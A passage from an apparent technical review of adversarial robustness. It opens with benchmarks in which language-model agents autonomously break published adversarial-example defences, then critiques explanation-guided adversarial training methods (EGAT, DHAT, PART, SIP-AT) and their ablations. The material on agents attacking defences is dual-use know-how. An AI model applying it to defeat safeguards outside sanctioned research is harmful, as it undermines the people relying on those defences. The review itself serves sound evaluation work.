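Much of this evaluation no longer requires an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can break defences against adversarial examples on their own. It contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code for a defence and 1,000 images, and must perturb each image by no more than a fixed amount (8/255 for CIFAR-10).

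Their agent had to complete four stages: run the defended network correctly, make it differentiable so that gradients were available, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half its clean value.

The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 published defences running, made 22 differentiable and successfully attacked 11. Many failures had more to do with software than with robustness. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. A defence may therefore survive such an agent only because its code is hard to work with.

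Later models did better. In the conference version of the study, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and a combination of agents broke 37%. The combination broke 87% of the simplified defences. These models are now more than a year old, so current agents would probably break more.

Agents have also made progress against defences for language models. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used coding assistants to weaken three recent defences, and in *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *Claudini* proposes making attacks by such agents the minimum test for any new defence.

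A LIME-refined network would be easy for an agent to set up as a target, since the agent would need only the trained weights and the scale of the pixel values. Agents failed most often at the first stage, running the defence, but this is trivial for an ordinary ResNet-18, which is also already differentiable. Carlini and colleagues left most variants of adversarial training out of their benchmark for a related reason. The variants differ in how the network is trained, but an attacker can treat them all alike.

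## Explanation-guided adversarial training with stronger attacks and ablations

Several methods related to LIME-guided refinement also use attributions during adversarial training, but they train on multi-step attacks instead of FGSM. Their papers include results with the explanation component removed or comparisons with plain adversarial training. These experiments come closer to the comparison that the LIME papers lack.

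### The four terms of EGAT

The most detailed ablation comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. Their method, EGAT, minimises a sum of four terms:

$$L_{\mathrm{EGAT}} = L(\theta, x, y) + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{adv}} + L_{\mathrm{guide}} + L_{\mathrm{mix}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The adversarial term compares the clean image with a PGD example made from it:

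$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + 0.2\,\big\|H(x) - H(x^{\mathrm{adv}})\big\|_2$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. If the network gives "dog" and "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image but 0.3 and 0.7 on the attacked one, the divergence is about 0.79. The second part compares the network's Grad-CAM heat maps $H$ for the two images and penalises the network if the map changes under attack. Without the heat maps, this term would be close to the one in TRADES.

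The guide-map term, $L_{\mathrm{guide}}$, is the binary cross-entropy between the heat map and a guide map $M(x)$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the image as the guide map to avoid the labour of having people draw one. Chen, Chen and colleagues reason that brightness and contrast often follow the outlines of objects.

But brightness is a poor substitute for relevance in many photographs. For a black dog with a brightness of 0.1 on snow with a brightness of 0.9, the term is smallest when the heat map is also 0.1 on the dog and 0.9 on the snow. For each snow pixel, the term is about 0.33 when the heat-map value is 0.9 and about 2.08 when it is 0.1, so training pushes the network towards relying on the background.

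The mixing term blends two training images of the same class, for example 70% of one dog photograph and 30% of another. The network must classify the blend correctly, and its heat map for the blend should match the two original heat maps blended in the same proportions. A final part of the term penalises the total size of the heat map, which conflicts with the guide map wherever the image is bright.

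### Robust accuracy on photographs from eight domains

Chen, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 separately on each of eight sets of photographs. Four sets make up VLCS, a benchmark with five kinds of object, and the other four make up Terra Incognita, a collection of camera-trap photographs from four locations. They tested the models against ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. The table gives robust accuracy, and its third column shows the best result among six competing methods on each set.

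| Domain | Ordinary training | Best competing method | EGAT without guide-map term | Full EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5% | 77.4% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 7.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 7.0% | 12.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 15.6% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Location 38 | 9.8% | 41.9% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Location 43 | 16.4% | 18.4% | 49.6% | 48.3% |
| Location 46 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
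| Location 100 | 12.1% | 24.0% | 62.4% | 55.3% |

Full EGAT is 13 to 48 points ahead of the best competitor, but none of the six competitors is plain PGD adversarial training. They include a uniform gradient penalty, a method for stabilising attributions and three methods aimed mainly at new settings rather than attacks. We would expect almost any network trained on PGD examples to beat them by a large margin.

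The fourth column is more informative. Without the guide-map term, robust accuracy is higher in five domains, identical in one and lower in two. On average, robust accuracy is 1.6 points lower with the guide map. Most of this difference comes from Location 100, and Chen, Chen and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so the guide map may have no real effect on robustness, and these results give no evidence that it helps.

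The guide map seems to help clean accuracy instead. The next table leaves out Caltech101, where robust accuracy is close to its ceiling with or without the guide map.

| Domain | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, no guide-map term | Clean, no adversarial term | Clean, full EGAT | Robust, no adversarial term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 76.2% | 74.0% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 11.3% |
| SUN09 | 81.3% | 82.2% | 82.6% | 83.6% | 7.4% |
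| VOC2007 | 84.9% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 86.7% | 17.2% |
| Location 38 | 86.0% | 82.5% | 87.2% | 85.2% | 36.2% |
| Location 43 | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.8% | 81.7% | 18.9% |
| Location 46 | 79.1% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 78.7% | 4.4% |
| Location 100 | 92.3% | 91.2% | 93.9% | 91.2% | 26.6% |

Removing the guide-map term lowers clean accuracy in six of these seven domains, though by less than a tenth of a point at Location 100. On average across the seven, the guide map raises clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowers robust accuracy by 2.0 points. A lower weight on the adversarial term might have produced the same trade-off without a guide map.

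Removing the adversarial term has a far larger effect. Average robust accuracy over the seven domains falls from 50.5% to 17.4%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training. The eight-point advantage over ordinary training could come from the guide map or the mixing term, and the ablation can't separate their effects. Chen, Chen and colleagues write that they kept the mixing term in every variant, but their figures for the variant without the guide map or the adversarial term are identical to those for ordinary training.

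The ablation also can't show how EGAT compares with plain adversarial training. The variant without the guide map still matches heat maps between clean and attacked images and still mixes images and their maps, so we can't tell whether matching the maps contributes to robustness. A variant with only the ordinary loss and the KL term would have provided the missing comparison.

Full EGAT has a slightly higher average clean accuracy than ordinary training (83.7% against 82.9%), which is unusual for adversarial training. The modest attack budget and the mixing may explain it. Each domain also has few images, and Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data is scarce.

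### Explanation quality and the guide map

Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that the guide map is worth using for its explanations even where it reduces robustness somewhat. They evaluate the explanations with two measures. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the true class's probability falls when the highest-scoring region is removed, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is how much the probability falls when only that region remains, so lower is better.

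Their figures only partly support this conclusion. Adding the guide map improves comprehensiveness in four of the eight domains and sufficiency in two, and worsens each in the rest. The examples they discuss, Location 46 and Caltech101, are among the most favourable. At Location 46, comprehensiveness rises from 37.7 to 58.4, but sufficiency worsens from 33.1 to 52.1.

They also tested how much the guide map's quality matters by training on one domain and measuring clean accuracy on three others. (The caption gives the training domain as VOC2007, but the figures match those for Caltech101 elsewhere in the paper.) With the greyscale map, accuracy averaged 41.3% across LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007. Adding slight noise to the map lowered this only to 41.1%, while heavy noise, with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, lowered it to 38.4%. Maps labelled by people raised it to 47.5%.

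The gain from human labels suggests that guide maps can help a network work in new settings and that greyscale copies provide only a little of that benefit. The uniform gradient penalty, which needs no guide map, averaged 43.0% in the same test, slightly more than EGAT with greyscale maps. No experiment measured how the guide map's quality affects robust accuracy, so we don't know whether human labels would also make the network harder to attack.

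EGAT had the best average rank across twelve pairs of training and test domains, but some of its competitors' figures look like copying errors. One competitor has an accuracy of 34.75% when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09, and exactly the same accuracy when the two are swapped. Its figures also match in both directions for two more pairs of domains, and a second competitor's match for three. Ordinary training on SUN09 reached 73.45% on Caltech101, so the first competitor's 34.75% in that direction is probably wrong.

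### EGAT's theory and training time

The theory behind EGAT applies a limit like Finlay and Oberman's to changes in the background alone. For a background change of Euclidean size $d$ and a gradient that changes at a rate of at most $\kappa$, the limit is

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \|\nabla_{\mathrm{bg}} f(x)\|\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa d^2$$

This holds for any sufficiently smooth network, however it was trained. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that EGAT is provably more stable than standard adversarial training, but they don't prove that EGAT reduces either the background gradient or $\kappa$. Their analysis also uses the gradient itself as the attribution, whereas the training uses Grad-CAM.

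The limit is also very loose for a real change of background. Suppose half of a 224-by-224 colour image is background, and each of the background's roughly 75,000 pixel values changes by 0.4. Then $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2$ is about 6,000, so the formula gives no useful limit on a probability unless $\kappa$ is below 1/6,000.

Chen, Chen and colleagues report that EGAT increases training time per epoch by 16%, but they don't name the baseline. It can't be ordinary training if EGAT trains on ten-step PGD examples, because ten attack steps need about ten extra forward and backward passes. The baseline is more plausibly another slow method. Computing the heat maps may add little time, but the paper doesn't time them separately from the attack.

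Chen, Chen and colleagues also report no AutoAttack result for EGAT. Besides PGD, they used FGSM, FGSM with momentum, and an attack that uses an image generator. EGAT outperformed the competitors they tested in most cases. None of these attacks can replace AutoAttack's gradient-free Square attack, so the results don't fully rule out gradient masking.

### Subtracting the background's influence

Debiased high-confidence adversarial training (DHAT) has AutoAttack results. It builds on an earlier method, UIAT, which trains the network to give attacked images outputs like those for *inverse adversarial examples*, images altered slightly to make the network more confident of the correct label. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that the extra confidence came partly from the background. As the inverse attack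 grew stronger, the UIAT network's heat maps overlapped more with the background than those of a network given ordinary adversarial training, but no more with the object.

DHAT tries to remove the background's share of the confidence in four steps:

1. Make an ordinary adversarial example and an inverse example from each training image.
2. Use Grad-CAM to find pixels with low scores, and treat them as background. Blacken everything else in the inverse example.
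3. Run the network on the whole inverse example and on its background alone, giving logits $z$ and $z^{\mathrm{bg}}$.
4. Train the logits for the attacked image to match $z - z^{\mathrm{bg}}$ instead of $z$.

Suppose the logits for "cow", "horse" and "ship" are 8, 3 and 0 for the whole image, and 3, 1 and 0 for the grass alone. Subtracting the grass logits leaves 5, 2 and 0. The target probability for "cow" falls from 0.993 to 0.947 because the grass no longer contributes to the score.

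A second penalty encourages the logits for the whole image to point in a different direction from the background logits. It splits $z$ into a part parallel to $z^{\mathrm{bg}}$ and a part perpendicular to it, and rewards a longer perpendicular part:

$$L_{\mathrm{perp}} = -\left\|\,z - \frac{z \cdot z^{\mathrm{bg}}}{\|z^{\mathrm{bg}}\|^2}\, z^{\mathrm{bg}}\right\|$$

If $z = (3, 4)$ and $z^{\mathrm{bg}} = (1, 0)$, the perpendicular part is $(0, 4)$, with length 4. A network can also lengthen this part by doubling all its logits, without relying less on the background. Larger logits can weaken attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, which makes the AutoAttack results especially important.

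### What DHAT adds

The table lists clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy for a WideResNet, a larger network than ResNet-18. CFA is another variant of adversarial training that adjusts its settings for each class.

| Dataset and budget | UIAT | DHAT | CFA | CFA with DHAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 82.94% / 52.17% | 83.95% / 53.10% | 84.43% / 51.85% | 84.49% / 54.05% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 57.65% / 29.03% | 59.14% / 30.17% | 60.92% / 28.04% | 61.54% / 30.93% |
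| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.64% / 40.18% | 65.90% / 41.70% | 65.38% / 39.65% | 66.26% / 42.45% |

DHAT improves on UIAT in both clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets. The gains under AutoAttack are 0.9 to 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the gain under ten-step PGD is 1.8 points, about twice the AutoAttack gain, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the improvement. Adding DHAT to CFA gives larger gains, 2.2 to 2.9 points, but it introduces inverse examples as well as the background correction.

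The ablation separates the two corrections, probably using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 78.03% | 55.03% | 48.35% |
| Background subtraction only | 78.79% | 56.56% | 49.47% |
| Perpendicular penalty only | 78.50% | 56.22% | 49.73% |
| Both | 79.28% | 57.21% | 50.25% |

Zhang, Weng and colleagues describe the corrections as improvements over UIAT, so the first row isn't plain adversarial training either. Unlike EGAT's guide map, each correction raises robust accuracy when added to a network that already trains on attacks. The combined gain of 1.9 points is small, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs, but there are gains across several networks and datasets. On the WideResNet, DHAT took only about 1% longer per epoch than UIAT.

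The subtraction may have helped for a reason unrelated to backgrounds. In the cow example, it made the target less confident, and softer targets can reduce overfitting by themselves. A good control would subtract the logits for a random image region of the same size, but the ablation doesn't include this.

Two other experiments suggest that the mask's location does matter. In one, raising the threshold so that more pixels counted as background first improved accuracy, then sharply reduced it once the mask covered parts of the object. In the other, on CIFAR-10, replacing Grad-CAM with Segment Anything, a large pre-trained network for outlining objects, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.10% to 56.38% and clean accuracy from 83.95% to 85.65%. This is some of the best evidence that choosing the right region can improve robust accuracy. But Segment Anything was trained on outside data, and its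 masks probably also differ from Grad-CAM's in size.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues measure reliance on spurious features by the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, DHAT reduced this gap from 9.4 points to 3.5. Most of the reduction came from training accuracy under AutoAttack falling from 61.5% to 56.6%, while test accuracy rose by only one point. The smaller gap shows that the network overfitted less, but not that it ignored backgrounds, because the training and test images presumably share the same correlations between objects and backgrounds.

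### Changing which pixels the training attack can alter

Attributions can also control the attack itself. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PART, which lets the training attack change high-scoring pixels by up to 8/255 and all others by up to 7/255. PART first runs 20 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, because an untrained network's Grad-CAM maps would be unreliable. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) introduces SIP-AT, which does almost the opposite. It doesn't let the training attack change the important pixels at all, so the network can still learn useful non-robust features there.

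Both studies compare against plain PGD adversarial training and test with AutoAttack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PART raised clean accuracy from 82.58% to 83.42% and left robust accuracy at 8/255 almost unchanged (41.63% to 41.74%). On photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy rose by 2.1 points and robust accuracy by 0.2.

A slightly smaller perturbation budget in training would also raise clean accuracy. Between Hou and Liu's networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255, clean accuracy fell by about 1.1 points and robust accuracy rose by about 1.6 points for each extra 1/255. PART's gain in clean accuracy is about what we would expect from lowering the budget by 1/255 on most pixels, but without the corresponding loss of robust accuracy. This could be a benefit of choosing pixels by importance. Testing that would require lowering the budget on the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

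SIP-AT chooses the smallest set of pixels that accounts for at least half of the total absolute gradient of a second, adversarially trained network. The table compares SIP-AT with plain adversarial training at two attack budgets, with results averaged over five runs. The bird photographs cover 200 species.

| Data and network | Plain: clean | Plain: 2/255 | Plain: 8/255 | SIP-AT: clean | SIP-AT: 2/255 | SIP-AT: 8/255 |
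|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.39% | 62.14% | 28.40% | 82.34% | 72.40% | 35.10% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 83.85% | 75.96% | 45.52% | 86.07% | 75.73% | 36.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 53.98% | 40.75% | 14.76% | 58.97% | 42.67% | 11.79% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 57.39% | 44.17% | 17.23% | 63.93% | 46.74% | 13.00% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 34.63% | 22.19% | 4.59% | 57.21% | 31.68% | 1.64% |
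| Birds, DenseNet | 37.44% | 24.99% | 5.68% | 63.32% | 36.69% | 1.69% |

SIP-AT has higher clean accuracy in every row and lower accuracy at 8/255 in five of six. The exception is the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the plain baseline is weak. Pan and Yao's PGD-trained ResNet-18 did better than SIP-AT on both clean images and AutoAttack. In the other rows, SIP-AT behaves much like training with a smaller attack budget, which also raises accuracy under weak attacks and lowers it under strong ones.

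For the bird images, Redgrave and Czajka also used outlines drawn by people. Protecting the outlined bird gave better results than plain adversarial training at every budget. With the ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 52.28% and accuracy at 8/255 was 5.04%. Protecting the gradient-based pixels gave higher clean accuracy but much less resistance to strong attacks. Those pixels sometimes lay outside the bird, for example on a hummingbird feeder.

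*Friendly adversarial training*, which uses no attributions, trains on the mildest perturbations that still cause an error instead of the worst ones. On both networks trained on bird images, it beat even SIP-AT with human outlines on clean accuracy and on robust accuracy at all four perturbation budgets. With the ResNet-50, it reached 53.19% clean accuracy and 5.60% robust accuracy at 8/255.

PART weakens the attack on unimportant pixels, while SIP-AT removes it from important ones, and both can raise clean accuracy. The simplest explanation is that both make the training attack weaker overall. Results for PART seem to depend on the training setup. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests on the two CIFAR datasets, PART did better than plain adversarial training with one combination of network and dataset, but with the other three it did worse on both clean images and attacks at 8/255.

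### Training for stable attributions

EGAT's heat-map matching belongs to an older line of work on keeping attributions stable. A small perturbation can leave a network's prediction unchanged while completely rearranging its attribution map. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trained networks to resist this by penalising integrated gradients, as in Chalasani and colleagues' result for single-layer models:

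$$L(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x, x+\delta)\big)$$

The function $s$ measures the size of the attribution change. If it sums the contributions, the total is $L(x+\delta) - L(x)$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the objective is ordinary adversarial training. But contributions can cancel in this sum. If an attack makes one pixel contribute $+0.3$ and another $-0.3$, the sum is zero even though the map has changed. Summing absolute values gives 0.6 and penalises the change. Their method IG-NORM uses absolute values, and IG-SUM-NORM combines the two approaches.

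In *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, Singh, Kumari and colleagues trained networks to make the gradient for the correct class resemble the image. Their method, ART, searches for the perturbation that most reduces this resemblance, then trains on the perturbed image. The table compares both methods with PGD adversarial training. Overlap is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that stay among the highest after an attack on the attribution map.

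| Dataset | Method | Robust, PGD training | Robust, stable maps | Overlap, PGD training | Overlap, stable maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 92.47% | 88.17% | 62.56% | 72.45% |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 73.01% | 70.26% | 46.12% | 72.08% |
| Traffic signs | IG-SUM-NORM | 83.24% | 77.12% | 68.85% | 74.04% |
| Flowers | IG-SUM-NORM | 41.91% | 47.06% | 55.87% | 66.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | ART | 44.07% | 37.58% | 69.00% | 92.90% |
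| House numbers | ART | 50.12% | 43.56% | 39.67% | 61.37% |
| Traffic signs | ART | 87.49% | 84.66% | 86.13% | 91.96% |
| Flowers | ART | 69.85% | 33.08% | 80.84% | 79.84% |

The maps became more stable in seven of the eight comparisons, but robust accuracy fell in seven. It rose only for IG-SUM-NORM on flowers, where the PGD-trained network used for comparison had 41.91% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues report 69.85% for PGD training on the same dataset with a different network, so the increase may reflect a weak baseline.

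ART had higher clean accuracy than PGD training on all four datasets (89.84% vs. 87.32% on CIFAR-10). It was also more accurate under a Euclidean attack that neither network had trained against (39.65% vs. 29.68%). However, it was clearly less robust under the per-pixel attack that most CIFAR studies use.

A model's prediction can change even when its attribution map is stable, partly because the usual measures of stability compare only the ranking of pixels. Suppose three patches contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the score for "dog", and an attack reduces these to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The map counts as perfectly stable because the ranking is unchanged, but the total score has fallen by 90%.

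A map can also be stable while highlighting the wrong feature. If a classifier recognises cows only by the grass, and small attacks barely change its response to grass, its map will highlight the grass before and after each attack. The stability penalty is then already close to zero, so it does little to discourage the classifier's reliance on grass. Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that robust attribution "does not necessarily mean that the attribution is correct". They suggest that it might still help to remove spurious correlations, but they didn't test this.
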